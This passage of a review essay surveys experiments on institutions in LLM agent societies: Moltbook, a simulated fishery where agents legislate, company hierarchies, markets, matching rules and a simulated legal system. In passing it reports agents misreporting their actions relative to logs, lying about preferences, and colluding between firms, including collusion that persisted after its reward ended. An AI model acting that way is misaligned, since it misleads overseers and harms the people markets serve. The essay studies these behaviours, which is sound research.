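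*The Moltbook Illusion* traces Crustafarianism to a post on 29 January announcing that the Church of Molt was open and that 63 seats for prophets remained. The paper takes three things as signs of human authorship: the account posted at irregular intervals, the share of posts about the religion fell from 0.51 to 0.18 percent after the restart, and the post's humour was absurd. The humour is weak evidence because language models write parody easily, and the share could have fallen because interest in the joke faded. Someone may well have prompted the founding post, but the evidence doesn't firmly establish whether the founder was a human or an agent.

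Even a confession from the founder would show only where the religion came from, not whether agents follow it. Agents can follow a constitution that people planted, and they can ignore one they wrote themselves.

Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, defends the agents' originality with case studies of three agents. In Lewis's view, their posting patterns rule out human control. Some agents borrowed an idea from the study of hadith, reports about the Prophet Muhammad that scholars judge partly by the chain of people who passed them on. The agents used it to check where their memories came from and whether they could trust skills, which are add-on instructions that other people or agents supply.

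This would be adaptation in Krause's sense, since the agents used a human practice for a new purpose that suits software. It is a better candidate for function than Crustafarianism because there is an obvious test, which is whether agents that check the chain install fewer malicious skills than agents that do not. Lewis's argument does not need this test because it concerns how agents reason about their own workings, but a claim that the practice protects agents would need it.

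### Moltbook after its first weeks

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 for an undisclosed price. Cyprus Mail's *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026) reports that Moltbook's founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, joined Meta's AI research division. The site is still running. By early June it claimed almost 2.9 million registered agents, though it had verified a human owner for only about 207,000.

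*Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) uses an archive of Moltbook's first 100 days, which contains 3.1 million posts by 179,062 agents in 8,683 submolts. But *When Agents Talk* (2026) cites a study that found explosive growth followed by spam and declining engagement.

*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) followed the site for nearly five months and compared its content with ten million Reddit posts and comments by people. The agents' writing tended to converge on similar meanings. The agents that remained distinctive tended to draw on their human users' particular experiences and interests. The finding is a correlation, but it suggests people may supply much of the variety in an agent society. If so, removing human steering might leave agents with fewer new ideas for institutions and more familiar ones.

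*Governance by Design* (2026) argues that Moltbook has no mechanism for turning the norms that agents develop into government. Agents can agree that spam is wrong, but they cannot make the site enforce their decision. The rules with the clearest effect came from the company that owns Moltbook, which can enforce them. After it placed limits on new agents, their first-day activity fell steeply.

### Lawmaking experiments without enforcement

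Researchers have built smaller societies in which agents make rules, and most of these rules also lacked force. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) reviews several of these societies before introducing GovSim-SelfGovern, the simulated fishery.

| Society | What the agents did | Did the rules bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy-in-Silico (2025) | Held elections | No, the results had no effect in the simulation |
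| NomicLaw (2025) | Proposed, defended and voted on rules | No, nothing carried them out |
| Elected leaders in a fishery (2026) | Chose a leader to guide discussion | No, each agent still chose its own catch |
| AgentCity (2026) | None reported; the work proposes a constitutional design | Unknown, because no completed evaluation was available |
| GovSim-SelfGovern (2026) | Wrote and voted on laws in computer code | Yes, software applied the laws every round |

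An unenforced rule can still have an effect. For example, an elected leader who can't give orders might still persuade others to catch fewer fish. To detect such an effect, researchers would have to compare catches with and without the leader, because an election can take place without changing how much anyone catches.

Another project, Law in Silico, produced machine-readable laws, but special legislator agents wrote them, and the agents who lived under them had no vote. Rehm wanted the same agents to write the laws, approve them and bear the consequences.

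### A fishery with laws that take effect

GovSim-SelfGovern builds on GovSim, an experiment that *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced to study how agents share a natural resource. In the fishery version, the fish left in a lake reproduce each round, so agents that catch too many destroy the stock they all depend on.

Five agents share Rehm's lake for up to twelve rounds. The remaining fish double after each harvest, up to the lake's capacity:

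Next stock = the smaller of (capacity) and (2 × fish left after the harvest)

Each agent needs seven units of fish a round. If its catch falls short, it draws on its savings, and once these run out it starves and leaves the game permanently.

After each harvest, the agents discuss their problems, and any of them may propose a law, written as a short Python program. A law can limit catches, impose penalties, move money between agents and a common treasury, or expel a member. The software first tries the law on a copy of the society. If the law contains an error or breaks the rules of the simulation, its author has two chances to repair it. The agents then see a summary of the law and a preview of its effects, and decide by majority vote. If the law passes, the software runs it in every later round.

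A vote for a catch limit here changes how much each agent can take, unlike the village's vote for a two-sack limit, which produced minutes that nobody read. The experimenter still gives the agents a ready-made legislature, including the voting rule and a list of things a law may change, so the agents decide only the content of the laws.

Rehm ran the experiment with eight models: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, Qwen 3.5 Flash and 122B, and Mistral Small 4 and Large 3. Several are their makers' smaller, cheaper models. Each model played five times in every condition, giving 40 runs per condition. In the comparison runs, agents had the same lake and could talk to one another but could not make laws.

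The agents faced three levels of scarcity. In the abundant lake, capacity stays at 100, so the agents can take 50 fish a round indefinitely, and together they need only 35. In the strained lake, capacity falls to 65. The early surplus exactly makes up for the later shortage, provided the agents save it. In the fatal lake, capacity falls to 56, and the agents can take at most 28 without shrinking the stock. If five agents each take seven from a full lake of 56, 21 fish remain and grow to 42. After the next harvest, seven remain and grow to 14, which cannot feed everyone. Four agents would need exactly 28 and could continue indefinitely.

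Rehm's main measure is the share of runs that lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving.

| Lake | Without laws | With self-made laws |
|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Strained | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal | 0.0% | 2.5% |

In the abundant lake, lawmaking raised the survival rate by 22.5 percentage points, from 21 surviving runs to 30. Almost half the groups without laws had failed despite having plenty of fish, so their problem was overfishing, which a catch limit directly addresses.

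The measure does not count deliberate expulsion as a failure, so a group could succeed by expelling members before they starved. This makes Rehm's label of "intact" survival slightly misleading. But the average number of agents left at the end of the abundant runs also rose, from 3.12 to 3.98. The rise was not statistically significant, though it gives no sign that groups avoided starvation mainly by expelling members.

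The 22.5-point gain is also uncertain. Rehm paired each run that had laws with a similar run that didn't. In twelve pairs only the group with laws succeeded, and in three only the group without them did. If laws made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about 3.5 percent of the time. But Rehm made six such comparisons, which makes a chance result like this more likely, and correcting for that raises the figure to 21 percent. Lawmaking helped with five of the eight models and hurt with one, Mistral Small 4. The experiment is promising evidence that an agent institution can work under easy conditions, but a larger study could overturn it.

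### Why the advantage disappeared

The gain had already disappeared in the strained lake, where saving early would have been enough. As with premature load bearing, the institution managed a light task but failed at a heavier one. Part of the reason is visible in the records of proposals and votes, which is rarely true when a ministry fails.

Across all three lakes, the agents made 2,171 proposals and passed 531.

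| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare payments | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Expulsion, with the victim named in the preview | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Expulsion that would take effect only later | 4.5% | 7.1% |

The agents readily proposed expulsion but almost always voted against it. Their proposals were often harsher than necessary. In the fatal lake, four agents could have survived, yet 91 of the 118 expulsion laws that named victims would have removed two or more agents at once. Only one of the 91 passed. It removed four agents, including its author, and three of those four voted for it. That group was the only one in its condition to finish without starvation.

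Some of the opposition was self-interest. An agent running on Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own law 85 percent of the time when the law turned out to expel someone else, but only 3 percent of the time when it turned out to expel the agent itself.

How a law was presented also affected the vote. Rehm edited one law from a recorded game into two versions. The first expelled the victim immediately and named them in the preview, while the second delayed the expulsion to a later round. Agents approved the first version 8.3 percent of the time and the second 54.7 percent of the time. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Two-thirds of the voters who saw a summary of the delayed law mentioned expulsion in their reasons, and a large gap remained when voters could read the full code.

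A single added sentence could matter even more. In the fatal lake, agents accepted their own removal 91 percent of the time after reading that they had a duty to the community, and 2.5 percent after reading that they should follow their own interest. Approval for removing others fell by 28 percentage points when agents read that expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a warning, none of which the proposed law provided. It fell by only 10 points when they read that the expelled agent would die. The models may have learned to respect legal procedure from human writing, or they may just have noticed that the proposal broke a stated rule. Either way, whoever writes the ballot has considerable power over what such a legislature decides.

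Rehm then made three changes to the fatal lake's institutions. One let agents reason at length before acting, which raised survival from 2.5 to 27.5 percent, and all eleven successful groups survived by reducing their membership. Another put 100 units in the common treasury at the start. This also raised survival to 27.5 percent, but ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. The agents had to pass laws to distribute this money, so the gain still depended on lawmaking. At the lake's lowest capacity, a careful group of five falls seven units short each round, so the treasury could cover the gap for fourteen rounds, longer than the game lasts.

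When one agent could enact laws without a vote, every expulsion law now took effect, but survival rose to only 15 percent, which was not a statistically significant increase. The dictators enacted slightly fewer laws than the voting groups and did not have the extra time to reason, so the experiment cannot show how much of the remaining failure came from bad laws and how much from too few laws.

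## Human organisations and markets given to AI agents by designers

In the simulated fishery, the experimenter supplied a legislature and the agents decided which laws to pass. Designers often go further and give agents a complete human structure, such as a company with executives or a job market with fixed rules. These transplants are easier to judge than anything on Moltbook, because the designer can run the same agents on the same tasks with and without the structure.

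Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, express this comparison as a formula. They count an organisational principle *H* as constructive if

E[*R*(*S*; *H*)] > E[*R*(*S*; *H*₀)]

where *S* is the agent system, *R* measures its performance, *H*₀ is a baseline principle, and E is the average over a set of tasks. The verdict therefore depends on the tasks, the measure and the baseline. A company hierarchy might beat an open discussion and still lose to a simple queue.

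### A company that answers questions

*OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) organises agents into a company with three layers. In the top layer, a chief executive and the chiefs of technology and operations decide which skills and how much checking a question needs. In the middle layer, a drafter writes an answer, which a reviewer and a specialist may improve. In the last, a chief solutions officer writes the final answer and a compliance officer checks its format.

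The researchers compared this hierarchy with a single agent and with a flat team, in which agents with the same job titles talked as equals for up to three rounds. They used three tests. MuSiQue questions require facts from several paragraphs. SQuAD 2.0 questions are about a passage, and some cannot be answered from it. MuSR questions are about long stories, such as murder mysteries. The table gives scores out of 100.

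| Test | Model | Single agent | Flat team | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | GPT-5 mini | 51.3 | 50.3 | 69.0 |
| MuSiQue | GPT-OSS-120B | 38.0 | 48.4 | 57.6 |
| MuSiQue | Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5 | 14.6 | 32.6 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | GPT-5 mini | 31.3 | 28.8 | 63.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | GPT-OSS-120B | 26.6 | 31.1 | 63.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9 | 28.2 | 44.8 |
| MuSR | GPT-5 mini | 29.0 | 62.5 | 64.8 |
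| MuSR | GPT-OSS-120B | 50.7 | 69.0 | 59.5 |
| MuSR | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.3 | 37.4 | 34.0 |

The hierarchy did best in seven of the nine rows. It processed between 46 and 79 percent less text than the flat team, but far more than the single agent: about seven times as much on SQuAD 2.0 with GPT-5 mini.

Job titles alone seem to have helped little on the first two tests. The flat team averaged 34 points, close to the single agent's 31, while the hierarchy averaged 55 with the same titles. The hierarchy's higher score apparently came from its order of work and division of authority.

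Part of the gain may come from how these two tests are scored, which is by comparing the words in an answer with the words in the correct one. If the correct answer is "copper" and an agent writes "it was probably copper", it scores only 40 out of 100, because three of its four words are extra. An agent whose job is to write a short final answer can therefore raise the score without improving anyone's understanding. The flat team also had such an agent, but it was only one of seven with a say in the answer.

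Other gains look more substantial. When a SQuAD passage did not contain the answer, the single agent never declined to answer, and the flat team declined at most 3 percent of the time. The hierarchy, in its standard setting, declined between 19 and 37 percent of the time, though it still answered most of the questions it should have declined.

On MuSR, which credits only exact matches, the hierarchy scored lower than the flat team with two of the three models. Wang and colleagues also saw smaller gains on multiple-choice tests. The hierarchy may therefore be most useful for deciding whether to answer and how briefly.

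### Four ways to divide the work

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, judged hierarchy less favourably. The study used eight models and groups of 4 to 256 agents. It reports 25,000 task runs, but its table of experiments adds up to about 20,810. The tasks were invented business problems, such as planning a company's move to stricter network security.

A separate language model marked each solution from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness. The quality score is the sum of the four marks divided by 16, so the lowest possible score is 0.25. A pilot with eight agents running on GPT-4.1 mini compared four protocols on the harder tasks.

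| Protocol | How agents take on work | What each agent can see | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | In a fixed order, each chooses a role or sits out | The finished work of all earlier agents | 0.724 |
| Coordinator | One agent assigns roles to the rest | The coordinator's plan | 0.640 |
| Broadcast | All announce a role, then make a final choice | The others' intentions | 0.510 |
| Shared | All choose at the same moment | Roles from earlier tasks | 0.503 |

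These scores correspond to an average mark of about 2.9 out of 4 for the sequential protocol and 2.0 for the shared one. In a later test with 16 agents, the sequential protocol beat the coordinator by 12 to 14 percent with each of three newer models.

Suppose eight agents have to write the security plan. Under the shared protocol, three of them might write the legal section while nobody estimates the cost, because no agent sees what the others choose. Announcing intentions helps little, since two agents who both planned to write the legal section may both switch to estimating the cost. A coordinator prevents this duplication, but the division of labour then depends on one agent's first idea of what the plan needs. In a queue, the fourth agent can read three finished sections and notice that the cost is missing.

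Dochkina concludes that neither full control nor full autonomy works best. But the agents in the queue chose their roles as freely as the agents under the shared protocol did, and they had much better information than those agents. To measure the effect of freedom alone, an experimenter would have to keep what agents see constant and change only who assigns the roles.

Dochkina also compared self-chosen roles with fixed ones in groups of eight agents. With self-chosen roles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher (0.594, up from 0.574), but GLM-5 scored lower (0.519, down from 0.574). Dochkina infers that weaker models need a fixed structure. This is hard to reconcile with the 16-agent test, in which GLM-5 also scored 12 percent higher in the queue than under a coordinator. Perhaps a weaker model can choose its own role sensibly as long as it can read what others have already done.

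Groups of eight agents used 5,006 different role names over many tasks. Dochkina sees fixed roles as a copy of a human limitation, because a program can switch from architect to analyst without retraining. Gurney and Morstatter also doubted that agents need institutions that tie one skill to one worker. But an agent can take a new title without doing different work, so the count measures variety in names, not necessarily in work. An agent's decision to sit out a task is better evidence that it considered what it could add. In groups of 256, about 45 percent of agents were idle, and quality was no lower than in groups of 64. However, the tasks were easy, and every group size scored about 0.96 on them.

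Language models gave all the marks, and they may favour long answers. A queue is also slow because each agent must wait for the one before it. Even so, Dochkina's results are compatible with OrgAgent's. OrgAgent's hierarchy is partly a queue, since the reviewer reads a finished draft and the chief solutions officer reads the reviewed version. To find out whether its three executives add anything, researchers would have to run the drafter, the reviewer and the final writer without them.

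### The phantom bureaucracy

Software companies often pass work from a product manager to a developer and then to a tester. *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this chain works among people because they remember the project's history and share unwritten knowledge. Agent teams that copy the chain without the memory become what the paper calls a phantom bureaucracy.

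In the paper's imagined example, a user sends a vague request, and an AI product manager fills the gaps by inventing a detailed feature. A human developer might remember that the feature contradicts an earlier decision, and object. The AI developer has no such memory, so it builds the feature well. The program passes its tests because the AI tester compares it with the specification and not with the original request. Every role has done its job, but the user receives something nobody asked for.

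Wang and colleagues would keep a project's history in the code itself. A temporary repair, for instance, would carry a warning whose weight fades with time:

*M*ₜ = *M*₀ × e^(−λΔ*t*)

where *M*₀ is the initial weight, Δ*t* is the time since the repair, and λ determines how quickly the warning fades. If λ is 0.1 per day, the warning has half its weight after a week and about 5 percent after a month. Later agents could respond to it without knowing who left it, much as ants follow a scent trail.

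The argument rests on imagined cases, and the paper reports no experiment. A simpler remedy would be to keep the hierarchy but show the tester the user's original request and give the developer a log of past decisions. New employees in human companies also have no memory of the project and have to rely on files and colleagues. The lack of memory is a good reason to distrust a hierarchy whose members are badly informed, but a weaker reason to reject hierarchy altogether.

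The paper acknowledges that familiar roles help people understand what a system is doing, supervise it and decide who is accountable. But it objects to assuming that a structure suited to human supervisors is also the best way for machines to work internally. A hierarchy could therefore be useful even if it doesn't improve the quality of the work. Researchers could plant an error and measure whether supervisors trace it to its source faster when the agents have familiar roles. Neither OrgAgent's tests nor Dochkina's measured anything like this.

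### A simulated year in a software company

In *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?*, Zhu, Yue and colleagues (2026) checked whether tasks reached the roles on a company chart, as they should if the chart affects the work. They simulated a software company with 15 agents, three levels of seniority and three departments. Their system, TaskWeave, broke annual goals down into quarterly, monthly and weekly plans. It addressed the memory problem by storing each result with the agent responsible and the earlier work it used. One simulated year cost about $18 with GPT-4o mini.

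An expert who had managed technology companies estimated how the work should be divided among 11 roles, with data analysts, for example, doing 15 percent of the tasks and quality engineers 5 percent. The researchers then compared these estimates with the share of tasks each role carried out. Companies running on Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-v3 used most roles and came fairly close to the estimate. A company running on GLM-4-Flash overused some roles and neglected others, although its rules allowed a more even division.

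This comparison can show that a role exists only on the organisation chart, but not that a busy role makes a difference. Every agent in a company ran on the same model, so the data analyst's work might have been just as good under another title.

The companies also seemed to complete most of their plans. With Gemini, they finished 82 percent of monthly items on time and 93 percent eventually. With GLM, they eventually finished only 68 percent of weekly items and could not produce monthly plans clear enough to check. But the standard was lenient, because the instructions let a judging model count a task as complete if its goal had been "initiated or achieved", or if partial work clearly contributed to that goal. Like a PEFA assessor, the judge could credit only what was recorded in the documents, in this case the company's own summaries and files. When the researchers withheld important documents,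 the completion rate fell by roughly 50 percentage points.

Zhu and colleagues did not remove parts of the company one at a time, because they considered its processes too closely connected. Their results show that some models can keep a hierarchy active for a simulated year, but not whether the same agents would have achieved less without it.

### The same traders under five market rules

Markets offer a better test of function because experimenters can calculate the best possible result in advance. In *Artificial Institutions*, four buyers and four sellers could each trade one item per period. The buyers valued the item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and the sellers' costs were 30, 45, 65 and 85.

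The best outcome is three trades. If the buyers and sellers trade in that order, the gains are 100 − 30, 90 − 45 and 70 − 65, which add up to 120. A fourth trade would lose money. Only the trading rule changed during the experiment, while these values and the basic instructions stayed the same. Each of four models played ten markets of five periods under every rule.

| Trading rule | How it works | Average share of possible gains | Range across models |
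|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | All submit sealed prices and software matches them | 88.6% | 63.8–100% |
| Continuous double auction | Traders arrive in random order and accept or post offers | 71.5% | 35.2–89.1% |
| Posted offers | Sellers set prices and buyers choose | 66.5% | 54.8–74.8% |
| Posted bids | Buyers set prices and sellers choose | 66.2% | 51.1–85.8% |
| Bilateral bargaining | Random pairs each exchange one proposal | 56.4% | 33.2–81.0% |

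The call market did well, as experimental economists expect. They also expect a double auction to come close to the best result, and it did with some models but not with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which captured all the possible gains in the call market but only 35 percent in the double auction. In the usual human version of the double auction, traders can keep revising their offers. Here each agent had one turn per period, so a trader who made a cautious offer early could not improve it later.

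Random pairing also limits the gains from bargaining, whoever the traders are. If every trader had proposed its true value or cost, the average result would have been about 84 percent of the possible gains. Gemini's 81 percent was therefore close to the most possible under random pairing, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's 33 percent reflects many missed deals.

The side that posted prices received the smaller share of the gains. Buyers received 84 percent when sellers posted prices, but only 14 percent when buyers posted them. The agents evidently posted prices generous enough to attract a partner and gave away most of the benefit. Someone who copied a market where sellers post prices, in order to help sellers, would have helped buyers instead.

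### Matching rules and honesty

Some markets, such as the one that assigns new doctors to hospitals, have to match people instead of setting prices. In deferred acceptance, each applicant first applies to their favourite employer. Every employer provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. An employer can drop its provisional choice if an applicant it prefers applies later, and the matches become final when no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply.

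Economists have proved that this procedure produces a stable result if applicants are honest about their preferences. A result is stable if no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to the partners they received. Economists have also proved that the procedure is strategy-proof, which means that an applicant cannot gain by lying. But people often lie anyway, because they misunderstand the procedure or distrust it.

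Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested whether agents behave as the proofs assume. Five agents had to find partners among five others, either by negotiating freely for up to 30 rounds or by submitting a ranking to one of five matching rules. The experiment used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, five sets of preferences and 100 trials in each setting. Every agent could see everyone's preferences, which made it as easy as possible to see when lying would get it a better partner.

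Deferred acceptance gave a stable result in at least 86 percent of trials in every setting. Negotiation gave a stable result in at most 60 percent of trials when the software chose who talked to whom. It did better when applicants chose whom to approach, reaching 99 or 100 percent in three settings, but it was usually much less reliable.

Honesty followed a different pattern from the one in human experiments:

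| Matching rule | Can an applicant gain by lying? | Honest people in earlier experiments | Honest agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | No | 45–55% in one, about 72% in another | Close to 100% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, which sets aside some claims that only block other applicants | Sometimes | 65–70% | Fewer than under deferred acceptance |
| Random serial dictatorship, in which applicants choose in random order | No | 40–60% | Close to 100% |
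| Top trading cycles, in which applicants trade their priority at different employers | No | 87–96% in one, 56–72% in another | Mostly 70–90% with Gemini |
| Boston, in which each acceptance is final at once | Yes | Many lied | Far fewer than under the other rules |

In one human experiment, people were more honest under the efficiency-adjusted rule than under ordinary deferred acceptance, although only the ordinary rule is strategy-proof, meaning that applicants cannot gain by lying. The agents were more honest under the ordinary rule, which is closer to what theory predicts. But many agents lied under top trading cycles, which is also strategy-proof. In some job-market settings, these lies left fewer than half the results efficient. In the rest, some applicants could have done better without making any other applicant worse off. People in several earlier experiments had been more honest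 under top trading cycles than under deferred acceptance, but this advantage did not carry over to agents.

Hoshino and colleagues did not name the rules in the prompts or tell agents that honesty was the best strategy. The models may still have recognised deferred acceptance from textbooks, but that cannot fully explain the results, since textbooks also describe top trading cycles.

The agents also responded to what the market's participants were called, which does not affect proofs about matching rules. With identical preferences and rules, 60 percent of results were efficient on average when the prompts described job seekers and companies, compared with 67 percent when they described students and schools or parents and nurseries.

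### A town with courts and a legislature

A legal system is harder to score, because no calculation gives the ideal result. In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated a company and three workers in an isolated town for four months. The company tried to increase its profit, while the workers tried to increase their welfare, a weighted combination of cash, wages, working hours and the company's spending on safety. Language models also served as legislators, judges and enforcers, and another acted as a game master, deciding the result of each action. The researchers ran each version six times.

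Without any law, workers relied on negotiation, strikes and sabotage. These tactics worked at first, and the workers were better off than those in a town that also started without laws but had a legislature. Then the company began offering bonuses to individual workers. It tried to divide the workers eight times across the six runs, and in seven of those attempts fewer than two kept protesting.

In the town with a legislature, the company ignored early lawsuits because it had broken no law. In the second month, the legislators began to close loopholes, and the company looked for new ones. Workers' welfare eventually averaged 67.5, compared with 58.8 in the town without law. If the reported spread describes differences between runs, there were so few runs that a gap of that size would occur by chance about one time in six even if law made no difference.

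The researchers then corrupted the courts and the legislature, so that 70 percent of decisions in the workers' favour went to the company instead. This rule was bound to harm the workers, so the agents' response was more informative. Workers filed about half as many lawsuits, 3.7 per run instead of 7, while the company used the courts more aggressively, filing 4.3 instead of 0.8. A further experiment charged workers $200 to sue and marked them absent from work. Their average welfare fell from 74.7 to 69.6, but chance could easily produce a difference of this size.

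Laws in this town had consequences, unlike the council's votes in the village with the grain store. But a language model decided what followed from a strike or a lawsuit, whereas in GovSim-SelfGovern a program calculated how many fish were left. The language model was trained on many accounts of exploitative companies and labour laws that restrain them, so events in the town may have followed a familiar story. The experiment cannot separate that from an effect of the law.

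Wang and colleagues also asked 10,000 simulated people from each of four countries whether they would commit a crime in a tempting situation. With one model, the share who chose theft was close to the real theft rate in three countries. This match is limited evidence of realism, because the real rate counts recorded thefts per person, while the simulated one counts answers to one imagined temptation. With the other model, 12 percent of simulated people in one rich country chose assault, though the real rate is about 0.3 percent. When the prompt said that serious punishment was likely, none of the simulated people in that country chose any of the crimes. Real people still commit crimes that carry long prison sentences, so these agents respond to threats of punishment far more uniformly than people do.

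### What separates the successes from the failures

Transplanted institutions worked most reliably when the agents' tasks were simple. In a call market or deferred acceptance, each agent submits a price or a ranking, and software does the harder job of combining them. Results were usually worse and depended more on the model when agents had to find partners, time their offers or divide up a task without seeing one another's choices.

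However, although a program carried out top trading cycles as faithfully as deferred acceptance, the agents gave it false rankings. A proof about an institution applies to agents only if they behave as the proof assumes. These experiments suggest that designers have to check this for each model and even for each choice of names.

Company hierarchies have no such proof. Their success seems to depend on what each agent reads and when. OrgAgent's reviewer and the later agents in Dochkina's queue could correct or add to finished work, while the tester in the phantom bureaucracy never saw the request that would have revealed the mistake. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it by changing only the information each role receives.

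The transplant effect suggests another explanation, since imported law worked better where people already knew it or had adapted it. Language models have read about companies, auctions and courts, so unfamiliarity can hardly explain why some of these transplants did better than others. Adaptation is more plausible. Dochkina's queue keeps the division of labour but drops the manager and the permanent job titles, which agents may not need. But the evidence for adaptation is weak, because OrgAgent kept the manager and the permanent job titles and still beat a flat team.

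Model capability could also change the ranking. Many of these experiments used small or older models, some of which could not write a usable monthly plan. A more capable model might negotiate a stable match without a central rule, as GPT-5.2 did in one of the school settings, but it might also find profitable lies that the models in these tests missed.

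## Tests for form without function in agent societies

Researchers cannot run a country twice, once with its budget law and once without it, so they infer what the law does from gaps between rules and behaviour. They can restart an agent society from the same point, with or without a given rule, as many times as funding allows. The software can also log every action, so researchers don't need surprise visits to check whether an agent did its work.

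This makes the methods used on states easier to apply and also allows direct experiments. Researchers have already run some of the tests below on agents, at least in part. The others are proposals adapted from work on governments.

| Test | Procedure and measure | Result that suggests a hollow institution | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule and practice | Count how often agents break a rule they adopted | They break it as often as agents that never adopted it | Run on single agents, proposed for institutions |
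| Drafting and execution | Follow each proposal from draft to vote to effect | Many rules pass but few take effect | Run as far as the vote |
| Central and dispersed compliance | Compare tasks for one officer with tasks for every member | Officers do the paperwork while members ignore the rules | Proposed |
| Removal | Run the society without the institution and compare outcomes | Outcomes stay the same | Run |
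| Placebo | Keep the meetings and votes but disconnect the decisions | Outcomes match those of a binding institution | Run in a close version |
| Load | Raise the stakes, volume or conflict and compare outcomes | The institution doesn't help even with light tasks | Run for scarcity |
| Relabelling | Keep rules and payoffs but replace the human names | The benefit disappears with the names | Run for a single penalty |
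| Changed environment | Make the human template unsuitable and time the agents' response | Agents keep the old rule while results get worse | Run without an institution to revise |

### Rules on paper and in practice

The practice gap is the share of applicable cases in which agents do not follow an adopted rule:

Practice gap = cases in which agents break the rule ÷ all cases to which it applies

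Suppose twelve agents fish in a lake for 20 rounds, and after round 10 their council limits each agent to four fish a round. The limit then applies to 12 × 10 = 120 catches. If 42 of these exceed four fish, the practice gap is 42 ÷ 120, or 35 percent.

That figure means little without a comparison. If agents with no council take more than four fish 80 percent of the time, the limit has probably changed behaviour a lot. If they do so 35 percent of the time, it has changed nothing. The council could also eliminate the gap by setting a limit of 50 fish, just as a government can break fewer constitutional promises by making fewer.

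Enforcement by software complicates the measure. In Rehm's simulated fishery, for example, the final catches partly reflect how reliably the program applies the laws. Counting the agents that try to exceed a limit would better indicate whether they accept it.

A gap between agents' rules and their behaviour can reflect pretence or weak capacity, as it can in a ministry. *Empty Commitments* (2026) cites research in which agents agreed to follow a working procedure and then broke it, or wrote reports that differed from the logs of their actions. The paper itself studies promises that agents lack the means to keep when they make them, such as a promise to inspect the lake tomorrow when no program will run the agent then. An experimenter could give half the groups the missing tool. If the gap closed in those groups, this would suggest that the agents had been unable rather than unwilling to keep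 the rule.

The minutes of a meeting may be more useful for predicting what agents will do than for explaining why. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) studied agents playing poker, where researchers can check each step of an agent's reasoning. Agents mostly carried out the decision they stated, but that decision often did not follow from their own reasoning. Stated decisions may be less reliable in a council, because a council member has to remember a limit for many rounds, whereas a poker player acts immediately.

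An experimenter can compare drafting with execution by recording how many proposals agents write, pass, put into effect and obey. Rehm's agents rejected most proposals, but the laws they passed took effect. A hollow legislature would pass laws easily but fail to carry them out. Timing may matter too, since among the groups that expelled members, all seven that first did so within three rounds avoided starvation, compared with one of the six that waited at least six rounds. Rehm warns, however, that healthier groups may simply have been able to legislate earlier.

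African budget systems did better on tasks for a few central officials than on tasks for many people. The equivalent test for agents would compare the practice gap for the chair, who posts the catch limit, with the gap for members, who must each report their catch. The experimenter should count individual reports, because counting complete rounds could make reliable members look unreliable. If each of the twelve agents independently files its report 95 percent of the time, all twelve do so in only 0.95¹², or 54 percent, of rounds. Swapping the tasks in some runs, so that one officer reports every catch and every member posts the limit, would help separate the effect of how many agents do a task from the effect of its difficulty.

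### Removing the institution

Rehm's removal test compared groups with and without lawmaking, but experimenters can also remove one part of an institution at a time. *Behavior is Not Enough* did this in its common fund game, where each agent could contribute up to 10 points a round. The experimenters added or removed group discussion, a system that let agents favour partners with good reputations, and the private questions about agents' expectations.

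Only the private questions raised contributions with all four models, by 0.58 to 1.39 points. The agents' answers became part of their later prompts, so the questions may have reminded them what they thought they ought to do. Surveying agents to find out whether an institution works could therefore produce the cooperation that the survey is meant to explain. With agents, unlike people, the experimenter could avoid this by questioning a copy and never showing the original the answers.

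These tests compare groups that have an institution with groups that never had it. *PAVE* (2026) reviewed earlier work on agents and authority and found no study of compliance after experimenters withdraw enforcement partway through a simulation. Such a study could be hard to interpret. In a common fund game described in *Bias Cascade* (2026), agents punished one another at first and then stopped, but contributions stayed higher. An experimenter who removed the option to punish at that point might see no change and wrongly conclude that it had never mattered.

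Memory can also lead agents to continue a behaviour after its cause is gone, as *Sticky Collusion* (2026) found when agents kept colluding after the reward for it had stopped. A removal test should therefore include groups that never had the institution and, in some runs, erase the agents' full record.

### The placebo test and the function effect

Removing a council takes away its meetings, its speeches and its votes all at once. A placebo test keeps the meetings and the words but cuts the link from the council's decisions to what happens. In a medical trial, similarly, patients who take a sugar pill still see a doctor. Comparing the two versions of the council isolates what the decisions contribute:

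Function effect = mean outcome with the institution binding − mean outcome under placebo

The nearest published experiment concerns collusion between firms. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which two firms, each run by an agent, decided how much of two goods to produce. The firms could collude by each taking over one good and leaving the other to its rival. The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions and scored collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

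| Rules in the market | Average collusion score | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| A written ban in the agents' prompts | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Monitoring, warnings, fines and suspensions | 1.82 | 5.6% |

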